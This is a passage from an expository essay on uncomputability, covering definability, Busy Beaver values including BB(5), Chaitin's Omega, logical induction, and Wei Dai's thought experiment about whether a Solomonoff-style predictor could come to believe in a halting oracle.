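Here too, a precise definition turns the paradox into a proof. Let b(n) be the smallest number that no program of under n bits prints before halting. This function is well defined, and there is no contradiction, because its definition is not a program. If some program computed b, adding the number n to it would take only about 2 log₂ n more bits. For large n, the resulting program would have fewer than n bits and would print b(n), which contradicts the definition of b. So b is uncomputable, and no program can compute the length of the shortest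 program for a given number.

A program can still approximate that length from above, by noting the shortest program found so far, so the length is describable in Schmidhuber's sense. He shows that the same difficulty returns when the descriptions are themselves programs that never finish. The length of the shortest such description of a string is not describable. (The cryptographer Wei Dai has used Berry's paradox and Tarski's theorem to argue against universal priors.)

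### Models in which everything has a definition

Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, find a gap in what they call the math-tea argument. The argument is that some real numbers must lack a definition, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many formulas.

Which real numbers are definable depends on the language. If the language includes only the order of the real numbers, no number is definable, because every point on the line looks the same. With addition and multiplication, the definable numbers are exactly the algebraic ones, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. For example, √2 can be defined as the positive number whose square is 2. Adding the set of whole numbers or the sine function makes more numbers definable. For any fixed structure like these, the math-tea argument is correct,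 and some real numbers have no definition.

The argument has a gap when the definitions may refer to the whole universe of sets. Counting the definable numbers requires matching each one with its definition. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of set theory expresses "x is the object that formula ψ defines", so set theory cannot in general define this matching.

Hamkins and colleagues show that this leaves room for a surprising possibility. A model of set theory is a collection of objects, with a relation that plays the part of membership, in which all the axioms are true. If the standard axioms are consistent, some models are pointwise definable, meaning that every object in them, including every real number, has its own definition. John Myhill made essentially this observation in 1952. The construction has three steps:

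1. Start with a model in which some formula arranges all the objects in an order, such that any objects meeting a condition include a first one. Such a model exists if the axioms have any model at all.
2. Keep only the objects that have definitions, and discard the rest.
3. Check that the remaining objects form a model. If some object met a condition stated in terms of the remaining objects, then the first object to meet it has a definition, so it remains as well. It follows that every sentence true in the original model is still true, and every definition still picks out the same object.

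The axioms imply that the real numbers are uncountable, so this is true in the new model. Yet seen from outside, the model contains only countably many objects, at most one for each formula. These facts are compatible because "uncountable" means that no list contains all the real numbers, and this is true in the model as long as the model itself contains no such list. The list that matches numbers with their definitions exists only outside the model. If the model contained it, the diagonal argument would produce a real number in the model that was missing from the list.

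Cantor's theorem therefore holds in all these models, and the counting argument still works whenever a set-theoretic definition fixes how to read strings as descriptions, such as programs or formulas of arithmetic. The only conclusion that fails is the stronger one, that some real numbers must be undefinable in the language of set theory.

Hamkins and colleagues prove that every countable model of the standard axioms of set theory has an extension that is pointwise definable. *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory* (Hamkins 2022) gives a new method that also works for models of arithmetic. An object without a definition in one model may therefore have one in a larger model. These theorems do not show that the actual universe of sets is pointwise definable. No new axiom could state that it is, because no sentence or set of axioms in the language of set theory can express pointwise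 definability.

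## Drawing conclusions about an uncomputable object

An agent that has a definition of the halting set may still be unable to say much about its members. Although no program computes such an object, the agent can, to some extent, prove facts about it, find bounds on it, catch false claims about it, and hold sensible degrees of belief where it has no proof.

### What a theory can prove

The conclusions of a theory with computable axioms form a c.e. set. Suppose such a theory includes basic arithmetic and proves nothing false about programs. If program n halts, the theory can prove it, because the record of the run is a finite calculation. But the theory cannot prove every true statement of the form "program n never halts", because we could then computably list all the programs that never halt, which is impossible. It must leave infinitely many of these statements unproved, because if there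 were only finitely many, we could add the missing programs to the list by hand.

For example, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Consider a program that checks all the theory's proofs in turn and halts if it finds a proof of "0 = 1". If the theory is consistent, this program never halts, but the theory cannot prove that. We could add "this program never halts" as an axiom, but the theorem applies to the stronger theory too, with a new program.

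The Busy Beaver function shows where the limit falls in practice. BB(n) is the largest number of steps any halting n-state machine takes, so proving its value requires showing that no n-state machine runs longer than that and then halts.

| States | What people have proved about BB(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | only a lower bound, with hundreds of machines unsettled |
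| 215 or more | standard set theory, if consistent, proves no value |

### The fifth value

Tibor Radó, who invented the Busy Beaver function, wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983, though he had checked the last few machines by reading long printouts of their runs. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this number is BB(5). An online collaboration finished a proof in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

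There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that they never use. The proof avoids this repetition by building the machines as it runs them:

1. Start with a machine that has no instructions.
2. Run it until it needs an instruction that it does not have. At this point, the machine halts.
3. Make a new machine for each way of filling in the missing instruction, leaving out those that only rename states, and run each of these in the same way.
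4. If a machine never reaches a missing instruction, stop there. However one filled in its remaining instructions, it would run in exactly the same way.

This leaves 181,385,789 machines. The proof passes each one through a series of test programs, which output "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". (The collaboration calls these programs deciders, although none of them settles every machine.)

Most tests for machines that never halt look for a set of configurations that the machine cannot leave. A configuration consists of the machine's state, the contents of the tape and the machine's position on it. If the set contains the starting configuration, every step from a configuration in the set leads to another one in the set, and the machine halts in none of them, then it never halts. For example, suppose that whenever a machine in state A reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state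 A. The set could contain every configuration in which the machine is in state A with only 0s under it and to its right. Because the set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, it is often much easier to describe than the run itself.

The tests failed on 13 machines, and people had to write a separate proof for each. One of these machines enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

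The whole argument is written as a Coq program of more than 27,000 lines. Coq is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof. It also builds and tests the machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms. Although no program computes BB(n) for every n, people have used a program to establish BB(5) beyond reasonable doubt.

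### Six states

A six-state machine can run far longer before it halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* records that a contributor known as mxdys raised the lower bound twice in June 2025. Here 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The best bound from 2022 was a tower of about fifteen tens. The first new record was a tower of more than eleven million tens, and the second was 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1. The height of that second tower is itself a tower, whose height is a tower of about eight tens. Nobody can carry out such a run step by step, so the proofs use rules that each summarise many steps.

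BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports that mxdys's list of unsettled six-state machines fell from 964 to 797 during September 2026, partly because contributors used AI systems more. By 30 October the list had 608 machines. These figures count each group of machines that behave equivalently as one.

Some of the remaining machines will probably be much harder to settle than the rest. The collaboration calls a machine a "Cryptid" if its halting depends on a mathematical problem that seems very difficult. Many Cryptids resemble the Collatz problem, which asks whether one always reaches 1 by repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used an automated system to find exact Collatz-like rules for eleven more six-state machines, and proved the rules correct. They did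 not settle whether any of the eleven halts. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can solve all problems of a general Collatz type. This does not show that any particular problem is beyond proof, and Dos Santos and colleagues call the suggestion that this is so for six-state machines speculative.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), noting that they are keeping up a tradition of such predictions.

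### A machine that set theory cannot settle

For larger n, some values certainly cannot be proved from the usual axioms. Let Z be a Turing machine that checks the proofs of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, Z never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. If ZF also proves no false claim that a machine halts, it cannot prove that Z halts either.

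*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) described the first explicit machine that set theory cannot prove runs forever. It has 7,910 states and searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs instead of checking proofs directly. Other people soon found much smaller machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one with 748 states from the same year and one with 432 from August 2025. Four more reductions followed in October 2026, and on 21 October the smallest had 215 states. The wiki links to a formal proof about this machine in Rocq (formerly Coq). Adding the axiom of choice to ZF does not change which machines it can prove run forever.

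Let Z be the 215-state machine. ZF cannot prove the value of BB(215), because anyone with such a proof could run Z for that many steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that it never would. This finite check could be written out as a proof in ZF, which would then prove its own consistency. The same argument applies to upper bounds, so ZF cannot prove that BB(215) is at most k for any particular number k, however large. ZF can still prove lower bounds, using machines that halt.

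The same holds for every n above 215, because a proof of the value of BB(n) also yields every smaller value, since an n-state machine can leave a state unused. The first n for which ZF cannot prove the value therefore lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20. Even for smaller n, proving the value may require solving other open problems. For example, one 25-state machine halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a proof of the value of BB(25) would settle the conjecture.

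### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that an endless series of coin tosses begins with a halting program. Proofs about Ω are limited in a similar way. Chaitin proved that if a theory has computable axioms and proves nothing false about Ω, it can determine only finitely many of Ω's binary digits, even if those digits are scattered.

The proof uses the fact that no program much shorter than m bits can print the first m digits. Suppose that the theory settled infinitely many digits. For any k, we could then write a program that does the following:

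1. It goes through the theory's proofs until it has found the values of k digits. Let m be the position of the last of these.
2. It reads the other m − k digits, which we supply along with the program.
3. It puts all m digits in order and prints them.

For example, if the theory settles digits 1, 2 and 5, we need to supply only digits 3 and 4 to get the first five. The missing digits take m − k bits, the number k takes about 2 log₂ k bits, and the instructions and axioms take a fixed number of bits. When k is large, the total is much less than m, which is impossible.

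In *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chaitin gives an explicit limit on how many digits a theory can settle for a version of Ω based on the programming language LISP. If the shortest program that lists the theory's conclusions has N bits, the theory settles at most N + 15,328 digits. Stronger axioms can settle more digits, but only by adding roughly as many bits of information to the theory.

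Some binary digits of Ω are easy to find. Chaitin gives the example of a machine whose halting programs soon contribute a total of 127/128 to Ω. Since Ω is less than 1, its first seven digits must be 1s. Usually, though, one also needs an upper limit on what the remaining programs could add, which means proving that many of them never halt. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu combined a computer search with such proofs to find a little over sixty initial digits for one universal machine.

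A different universal machine gives a different Ω, and the theory may determine fewer of its digits. Robert Solovay constructed a machine for which the usual axioms of set theory, if they prove no false statements of arithmetic, cannot determine a single digit of Ω. The definition of Ω is still just as clear, so a person can understand exactly what a number is without having a proof of any of its digits.

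### Catching false claims

An agent may be unable to prove a claim but still able to reject it if it is false. This is true of claims that BB(n) = k and of claims that a program never halts, so an agent could accept such a claim from someone else and keep testing it. An agent cannot in general reject a false claim that a program halts, unless the claim includes a time limit.

Running programs eventually refutes any false claim that puts Ω too low, but refuting one that puts it too high may require a proof. In the toy example with five programs, Ω was 0.1011 in binary. The running total reaches 0.101 after five steps and never falls, which refutes the claim that Ω's digits begin 100. The claim that they begin 11 would be true if program 00 or program 0111 halted. Neither ever does, but an observer who only runs the programs would wait forever without learning this.

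### Do the axioms fix which programs halt?

If ZF cannot settle whether Z halts, do its axioms determine what "halts" means? Every consistent set of axioms has a model, by Gödel's completeness theorem. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that Z never halts, so ZF with the added axiom "Z halts" is also consistent and therefore has a model.

In this model, some object is the number of steps after which Z halts. It can't be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because for each of these ZF proves that Z has not halted by then, so it must be larger than all of them. A model whose "natural numbers" include objects like this is called nonstandard. The axioms of arithmetic also have nonstandard models. Such a model satisfies all the axioms, and no formula in the language of the theory is true of exactly the extra numbers.

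Every program that really halts also halts in all the models, because its run has an ordinary finite record that can be checked using the axioms. The models differ because in some of them further programs halt after a nonstandard number of steps. In a model where Z halts, BB(215) is a nonstandard number, and some digits of Ω may be different too.

A realist answers that the axioms describe the natural numbers but are not the only thing that determines which structure we mean. On this view, people understand what it means for a run to end after finitely many steps, and that is enough for the question of whether Z halts to have a definite answer. Realists can also cite a theorem that Richard Dedekind published in 1888. It shows that if the axiom of induction applies to every set of numbers, not only to the sets that formulas define, then all models of the axioms have the same structure, so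 none is nonstandard.

Sceptics reply that the phrase "every set of numbers" also needs an interpretation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1980 that any explanation of the intended interpretation only adds more sentences to the theory, and the enlarged theory still has unintended models. Joel David Hamkins went further in 2012, proposing that every universe of sets, including its natural numbers, looks nonstandard from some other universe.

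Realists sometimes appeal to Stanley Tennenbaum's 1959 theorem that no program can compute addition in a countable nonstandard model of the usual axioms of arithmetic. They argue that people add by following rules, so people cannot be working with a nonstandard model. A sceptic can answer that a program computes a sum only if it finishes after finitely many steps, so the argument assumes the notion of finiteness that is in dispute.

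But sceptics also rely on the notion of finiteness. Formulas and proofs are finite strings, and a theory is consistent if no finite proof leads from its axioms to a contradiction. Anyone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning should also doubt that there is a fact about which theories are consistent, yet the argument for nonstandard models began by assuming that ZF is consistent. It is therefore hard to be sceptical about halting while treating talk of theories and proofs as unproblematic, though this doesn't explain how people come to grasp the notion of finiteness.

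### Probabilities for sentences

An agent that can't prove whether a program halts can still assign a probability to it halting. In 1964 Haim Gaifman studied how to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Logical truths have probability 1, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman also considered a condition on sentences with quantifiers, which in arithmetic requires the probability of "for all numbers x, P(x)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "P(0)", "P(0) and P(1)", "P(0) and P(1) and P(2)", and so on.

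Gaifman's condition gives no weight to nonstandard models, because under it 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers. If Z never halts, an agent that is certain of every correct finite calculation gives probability 1 to each sentence "Z has not halted by step s". The condition then requires the agent to be certain that Z never halts. Applying the condition to one quantifier after another gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. No formula of arithmetic defines these probabilities, so no program can compute them or even approach them in the limit.

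The probabilities remain uncomputable without Gaifman's condition, as long as the agent must be certain of everything its theory proves. Suppose a program could compute them to any precision. Then we could write a program d that computes the probability of "program d outputs 1" to within 1/4. If the result is 1/2 or more, d outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. Because the run is finite, the theory proves what d outputs. If d outputs 1, the sentence must have probability 1, but the computed value was below 1/2. If d outputs 0, the sentence must have probability 0, but the computed value was at least 1/2. Either way, the error is more than 1/4, so no program can compute the probabilities to any precision we choose.

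A program can therefore at best assign probabilities and improve them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard for doing this well, called the logical induction criterion.

### The betting criterion

The criterion treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a sentence probability 0.3 on some day, anyone may buy shares in it from the agent, or sell them to the agent, for 30 cents each. Meanwhile, another program keeps listing the theorems of a theory such as ZF.

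A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that can be carried out by a program whose running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. Each day, we value the trader's shares in every way that is consistent with the sentences proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these valuations, but its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is an agent that no trader can exploit.

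If the theory proves a sentence, a logical inductor's price for it approaches $1. If the price instead kept returning to 90 cents or less, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share on each of those days. Every share would be certain to pay $1, so the trader would gain without limit and at no risk. By the same argument, the price of a sentence that the theory refutes approaches zero.

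If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the price settles at a value strictly between $0 and $1. If the price approached zero, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share when the price first falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total, but the number of shares would grow without limit, and since the theory never refutes the sentence, it would always remain possible that they all pay out. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation shows that the price cannot approach $1.

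A logical inductor can also become confident in sentences before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program writes down one provable sentence each day. The price of each sentence on the day it appears approaches $1 over time, even if its proof is found much later. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying the new sentences whenever they were cheap. For example, if an efficient program lists programs that all halt, the agent learns to expect each new one to halt without waiting for it to finish.

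### How to meet the criterion, and what it costs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by the same five researchers, proves that some program meets the criterion. Each day the program takes in more traders from a list of all of them and combines them into one trader, limiting how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. If the combined trader wants to buy a share, a higher price makes the trade less attractive.

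The guarantees concern what happens eventually. They don't include a date by which the price of a given sentence will be accurate, and on any particular day the prices may contradict one another. The computation also takes far too long to be practical.

Another limitation is that if the theory is ZF and it can't settle whether Z halts, a logical inductor will always give "Z halts" a positive probability, however long it watches Z run. Its probability that Z halts within any particular number of steps still approaches zero. *Logical Induction* proves a stronger version, in which the number of steps may grow from day to day as fast as any computable function. The agent therefore comes to expect that it won't see Z halt within any time it can compute.

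On this one question, an agent does better if it gives "program n halts" probability 0 until program n halts and probability 1 from then on, because it is eventually right about every program. But it starts out certain that every program runs forever, including the ones that halt.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that extending this success to all sentences of arithmetic has a drawback. Suppose an agent's probabilities are computable each day and converge to values that obey the laws of probability, and that the probability of every true sentence of the form "this program never halts" converges to 1. Gödel's method for making a sentence refer to itself lets us write a sentence S that states "for every k, the agent's probability for S falls below 1/k on infinitely many days".

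- If S were false, then for some k the probability of S would stay at 1/k or more from some day on. A program that searches for a later exception would then never halt, so the agent would end up certain that there is no exception. This implies that S is false, so the probability of S would approach zero, which contradicts the assumption that it stays at 1/k or more.
- So S is true. Its probability therefore falls below every 1/k infinitely often, and since it settles down, it approaches zero.

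The agent thus ends up certain that a true sentence is false. A logical inductor avoids this kind of error about sentences its theory cannot prove or disprove, including some that say a program never halts, because the probabilities it assigns to them converge to values strictly between 0 and 1.

Even good provisional probabilities carry little information about some objects. *Representations of Omega in Number Theory* explains that a program that predicts infinitely many digits of Ω will do no better than chance, even if it sees all the earlier digits and may skip any digit. By contrast, a program can correctly predict infinitely many states of the lamp under hypothesis B, where the lamp is on at step n if program n halts. It can do this by making a prediction only when program n has an obvious form, such as a single instruction to halt.

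### Antihydra

One six-state Cryptid, called Antihydra, shows what an agent can do with a program whose halting nobody has settled. Its run is equivalent to a short calculation, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives as follows. Start with h = 8 and a counter at 0, and repeat these steps:

1. If h is even, add 2 to the counter. If h is odd, subtract 1.
2. If the counter is −1, halt.
3. Otherwise, add half of h to h, rounding the half down.

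| Round | h | Even or odd | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 |

Antihydra halts if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd values as even ones. Nobody has proved whether this happens. The values of h grow roughly like powers of 3/2, and the wiki connects the question to an old unsolved problem of Kurt Mahler's about the fractional parts of such numbers.

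People have run the calculation for 2³⁸ rounds, or about 275 billion, and by then the counter was above 137 billion. So if Antihydra ever halts, the original machine must first run for a number of steps that has more than 90 billion digits.

We can estimate the probability that the counter ever reaches −1 by treating even and odd values as fair coin tosses. Let q be the probability that the counter ever falls to one below its present value. It does so in the next round with probability 1/2. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by one three times, which has probability q³. So q = 1/2 + q³/2. The solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To fall from n to −1, the counter must fall by one n + 1 times, which has probability qⁿ⁺¹. The counter is above 137 billion, so the estimated probability is less than 1 in 10 to the power 28 billion.

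The collaboration calls such a machine "probviously" non-halting, using Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". But the parity of each h is a fixed mathematical fact, so the figure is only as reliable as the assumption that the parities behave like coin tosses. A reasonable agent should give Antihydra a much higher probability of halting than the calculation does, because the numbers may have a hidden pattern. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor models of this type have predicted halting with probability 1 for machines later proved never to halt.

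## Judging whether an agent can believe in an uncomputable world

An agent can define the halting set and prove things about it while assuming that nothing in its world computes it. Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, asked what an agent with a universal prior would conclude if it met a device that seemed to compute the halting set.

### The alien box

In Dai's story, aliens tell people on Earth that some physical laws are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that answer one question an hour about whether a given program halts, and they provide a free sample. Nobody may open the box, but scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people want to buy one, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. All of the AI's hypotheses are computable, so it gives probability zero to a halting oracle and concludes that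 the sample has been right by chance.

Given enough evidence, people would take the aliens' claim seriously, so Dai concluded that a prior of this kind does not fully capture our intuitive idea of induction.

Four years later, Wei Dai (2009) raised the problem on a mailing list, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, replied that a universal prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to observations, and does not assume that the world is computable. Someone who believes in the box still makes predictions by some process of thought. If a program could carry out that process, the Solomonoff-Levin prior M gives it a positive weight, so M's total log loss exceeds the believer's by at most a constant, whatever the box does.

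Dai agreed that a person whose thinking is computable could not beat M at prediction, but asked about a person who consults the box while thinking. The bound still holds if the box's answers are part of M's data, because the person's predictions are then a computable function of those data. If M does not see the answers, the person may predict better than M, but only by having more evidence.

Abram Demski, another member of the list, pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument does not single out M. Other uncomputable priors dominate M, so they also match every computable reasoner.

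### Counting mistakes and placing bets

Dai then looked for tasks at which a computable agent would beat M. Suppose M's user must guess at each step whether the lamp will be "on" or "off", and always chooses the state with the higher probability. An opponent with a powerful enough oracle works out each guess in advance and sets the lamp to the opposite state, so the user is always wrong. A rival who always guesses "off" is right whenever the user guesses "on". The rival's lead grows without limit because the user guesses "on" infinitely often. Otherwise, the lamp would stay on forever from some step, and M would learn to predict that.

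Yudkowsky answered that one should score the probabilities, not the guesses. M's user guesses wrong at every step, but M's probabilities in this game must approach 1/2, because its log loss can exceed a fair coin's by only a constant. If the coin has weight 2⁻²⁰ in M, that constant is 20 bits. A prediction that gives the actual state probability 0.4 has a log loss of 1.32 bits, 0.32 more than the coin's, so M can make at most 62 predictions that bad.

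Dai's next examples used bets with very unequal stakes. In one, someone believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), where BB is the Busy Beaver function, and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). They cannot compute either number, but they can prove that the expected payoff is more than 1, because BB(101) is greater than BB(100). Dai concluded that a computable decision-maker can use an uncomputable probability distribution, as long as it can prove which option is better. Demski preferred to call these distributions incompletely specified, since the agent's logic can prove only some facts about them.

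Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case without a superintelligent opponent. Dai proposed a sequence with runs of 1s separated by single 0s, where the runs have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. The first three lengths are 1, 6 and 107. In each round, a player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0, and a bet on 1 pays 1/2¹⁰⁰ whatever the symbol is. After the first few runs, nobody can guess where a run will end, so a person who knows how the sequence works will always bet on 1.

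An agent that uses M bets on 0 whenever its probability for 0 exceeds 1/2¹⁰⁰. This happens at rounds that have a short description in terms of the earlier runs, such as the round at which the current run becomes twice as long as the last one. It is wrong each time and forgoes 1/2¹⁰⁰. Every new run contains such rounds, so the person's lead grows without limit, but ever more slowly. Dai also described a sequence whose runs grow much more slowly, in case anyone objected that the agent's mistakes were too rare to matter.

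The game is consistent with the bound on log loss. Giving 0 a probability of 1/2⁹⁹ when the next symbol is 1 adds almost nothing to the log loss, but it is enough to change the bet. For some other bets, the bound guarantees good results. Suppose a gambler divides all their money between "on" and "off" in proportion to their probabilities at each step, and the money on the correct state doubles. After n steps, they have their starting money multiplied by 2ⁿ times the probability they gave to the record, so a gambler who uses M always has at least a fixed fraction of what any computable gambler has. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore correct for log loss and for bets of this kind, but Dai's examples show it does not extend to every decision.

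### The cost of a million answers

A calculation can check the claim that the box was right by chance. If the scientists ask about programs 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, a correct box produces the same sequence as the lamp under hypothesis B.

Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, state a lemma that Barzdins published in 1968. By this lemma, for any c.e. set, a program given n needs only about log₂ n more bits to print which of the first n numbers are in the set. For the halting set, these bits encode how many of the first n programs halt, as in Chaitin's argument.

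Of programs 0 to 5 in the earlier example, 2, 0, 3 and 4 halt, in that order, and 1 and 5 never do. An agent that doesn't know how many halt can consider every number from 0 to 6. For each number, it runs the six programs side by side until that many have halted, then predicts 1 ("halts") for those and 0 ("never halts") for the rest.

| Supposed number that halt | Predicted answers for programs 0 to 5 |
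|---|---|
| 0 | 000000 |
| 1 | 001000 |
| 2 | 101000 |
| 3 | 101100 |
| 4 | 101110 |
| 5 or 6 | none, because the run never ends |

The correct answers are 101110. If the agent gives each of the seven possibilities a weight of 1/7, its total loss on these answers is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, compared with 6 bits if it gives each answer a probability of 1/2.

For a longer sequence, we need a mixture that doesn't depend on choosing n in advance. For each positive integer j, the mixture contains a group of hypotheses about the first 2ʲ programs, one for each of the 2ʲ + 1 possible numbers of halting programs. The group has total weight 1/(j(j + 1)), divided equally among its hypotheses, and the weights of all the groups add up to 1. Group 20 covers the first million programs, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The correct hypothesis in that group has weight 1/420 × 1/1,048,577, so the mixture loses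 at most 8.7 + 20.0 = 28.7 bits on a million answers.

A program can approximate this mixture from below, so the mixture is one of the semimeasures that M averages over. M's loss is therefore at most 28.7 + c bits, where the constant c depends on the universal machine but not on n.

| Number of answers | Fair coin's loss in bits | M's loss on halting answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 16.8 + c |
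| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 28.7 + c |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 39.9 + c |

In *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, Kummer proved that for some c.e. sets, a program that isn't given n sometimes needs about 2 log₂ n bits to print the first n answers. For a million answers, that is about 40 bits. M can do better because it doesn't have to stop after exactly n answers.

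So an agent that used M would not attribute the box's success to chance. Fair coin flips would produce all million correct answers with probability 1/2^1,000,000, while M assigns those answers a probability of at least 1/2^(28.7 + c). M gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less on fewer than 29 + c of the million questions.

M does much worse if the box displays the binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω. These digits are random with respect to a fair coin, so M's loss on the first n of them stays within a constant of n bits. Both sequences are uncomputable, but M can predict almost all of the earlier one and can't predict Ω's digits at all.

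### Certain of an eventual mistake

Dai's AI gave probability zero to the box being a true oracle, and M agrees with it about this. The probability that M gives to the first n correct answers falls towards zero as n grows. If it stayed above some positive limit m, the sequence would be computable, which we can show as follows:

1. Choose a fraction r that is less than m but more than half of m.
2. Since the probability falls towards m, some initial record of correct answers has probability less than 2r. Store this record in a program.
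3. Among the continuations of the record to any given length, at most one can have probability above r, because two would add up to more than 2r.
4. The correct continuation has probability at least m, so it is the one above r. A program can find it by approximating M from below.

The halting answers are uncomputable, so M's total loss on them must grow without limit, though only logarithmically. On most steps, M may assign a probability near 1 to the next answer being correct, and still assign probability 1 to the box eventually making a mistake or no longer answering.

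This need not affect any particular prediction. An agent that is certain a coin is fair also gives probability zero to every infinite sequence of tosses, including the one that occurs. But Dai's complaint was about what the agent believes, and if the box is a true oracle, an agent that uses M is certain of something false.

### Adding the box, and its imitations

The simplest repair is to add the box to the agent's hypotheses by hand. Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to M and 1/2 to hypothesis B. If the box is correct, this mixture loses at most one bit in total, and its probability that the box is a true oracle approaches 1. The repair doesn't make prediction harder in principle, because M's predictions are already only limit-computable and hypothesis B is limit-computable, so the mixture's predictions are too.

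One can object that finite evidence never distinguishes an oracle from a good enough computable imitation. For any finite set of programs, some time limit T is long enough for all the programs that ever halt to do so. A machine that answers "halts" exactly when a program halts within T steps would give the same answers as an oracle for that set. T may be enormous, but its description can be short, since the number of programs in the set that halt determines it.

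One question can sometimes expose a particular imitation. Suppose the imitation answers "halts" only if some fixed axioms prove this in fewer than a trillion trillion symbols. The scientists write a program that searches all proofs below that length for a proof that the program itself halts. It loops forever if it finds one and halts otherwise. If the axioms prove nothing false, no such proof exists, so the program halts, and the scientists can work this out without running it. A true oracle answers "halts", but the imitation does not. However, the scientists have to guess which axioms and limit the imitation uses, and another imitation might use stronger axioms or a higher limit.

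The objection applies equally to ordinary generalisations. However long a lamp has stayed on, it might go off after another trillion steps, but that doesn't make it unreasonable to think it will stay on. In the mixture of M and B, each correct answer to which M gives a probability below 1 moves the odds towards B. The odds shift very slowly because M includes the imitations. After a million correct answers, the odds in favour of a true oracle have risen by a factor of at most 2²⁸·⁷⁺ᶜ, and most of the increase may come from a few surprising answers.

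In practice the scientists would have even less evidence, because they could not check every answer. The device that reports halting times would be easier to check, at least when the times were short. The calculation of M's loss also applies to that device, because the runs used to work out which programs halt also show when they halt.

### What a computable agent loses

The figure of 28.7 + c bits applies to M, which no program can compute. Daylight and colleagues also state a second part of Barzdins' lemma, which is much harder to prove. It establishes that there is a c.e. set such that, for every computable time limit, a program that keeps to the limit needs a number of bits proportional to n to print the first n answers, even if it already has n.

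This rules out a computable predictor with a small loss. If a computable predictor gives a record a high probability, that probability yields a short description of the record, which a program can decode within a computable time limit. So in the long run, every computable predictor must lose at least some fixed positive fraction of a bit per answer on this set, though the fraction may be smaller for predictors that take more time.

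The scientists could ask the box these same questions. For each number i, they write a program that lists the set and halts if i appears, and they ask whether that program halts. M's total loss on the answers would grow like log₂ n, while the loss of any computable agent would grow in proportion to n. An agent that approximates M, or the mixture of M and B, and acts on the current value by some computable rule is itself computable, so M's guarantee does not apply to it here. If program 4 takes a million steps to halt, such an agent may expect the answer "never halts" until it has run the program long enough.

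Yudkowsky's reply therefore compares a person with an ideal that neither people nor machines can follow, if both are computable. A computable agent can still trust the box without being able to predict its answers. For example, when the box answers "never halts" about a program, the agent can expect that program never to halt, and it can use the box's answers to predict other things. These predictions depend on the box's answers, and a program can compute them from the record.

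### Patterns in an unpredictable record

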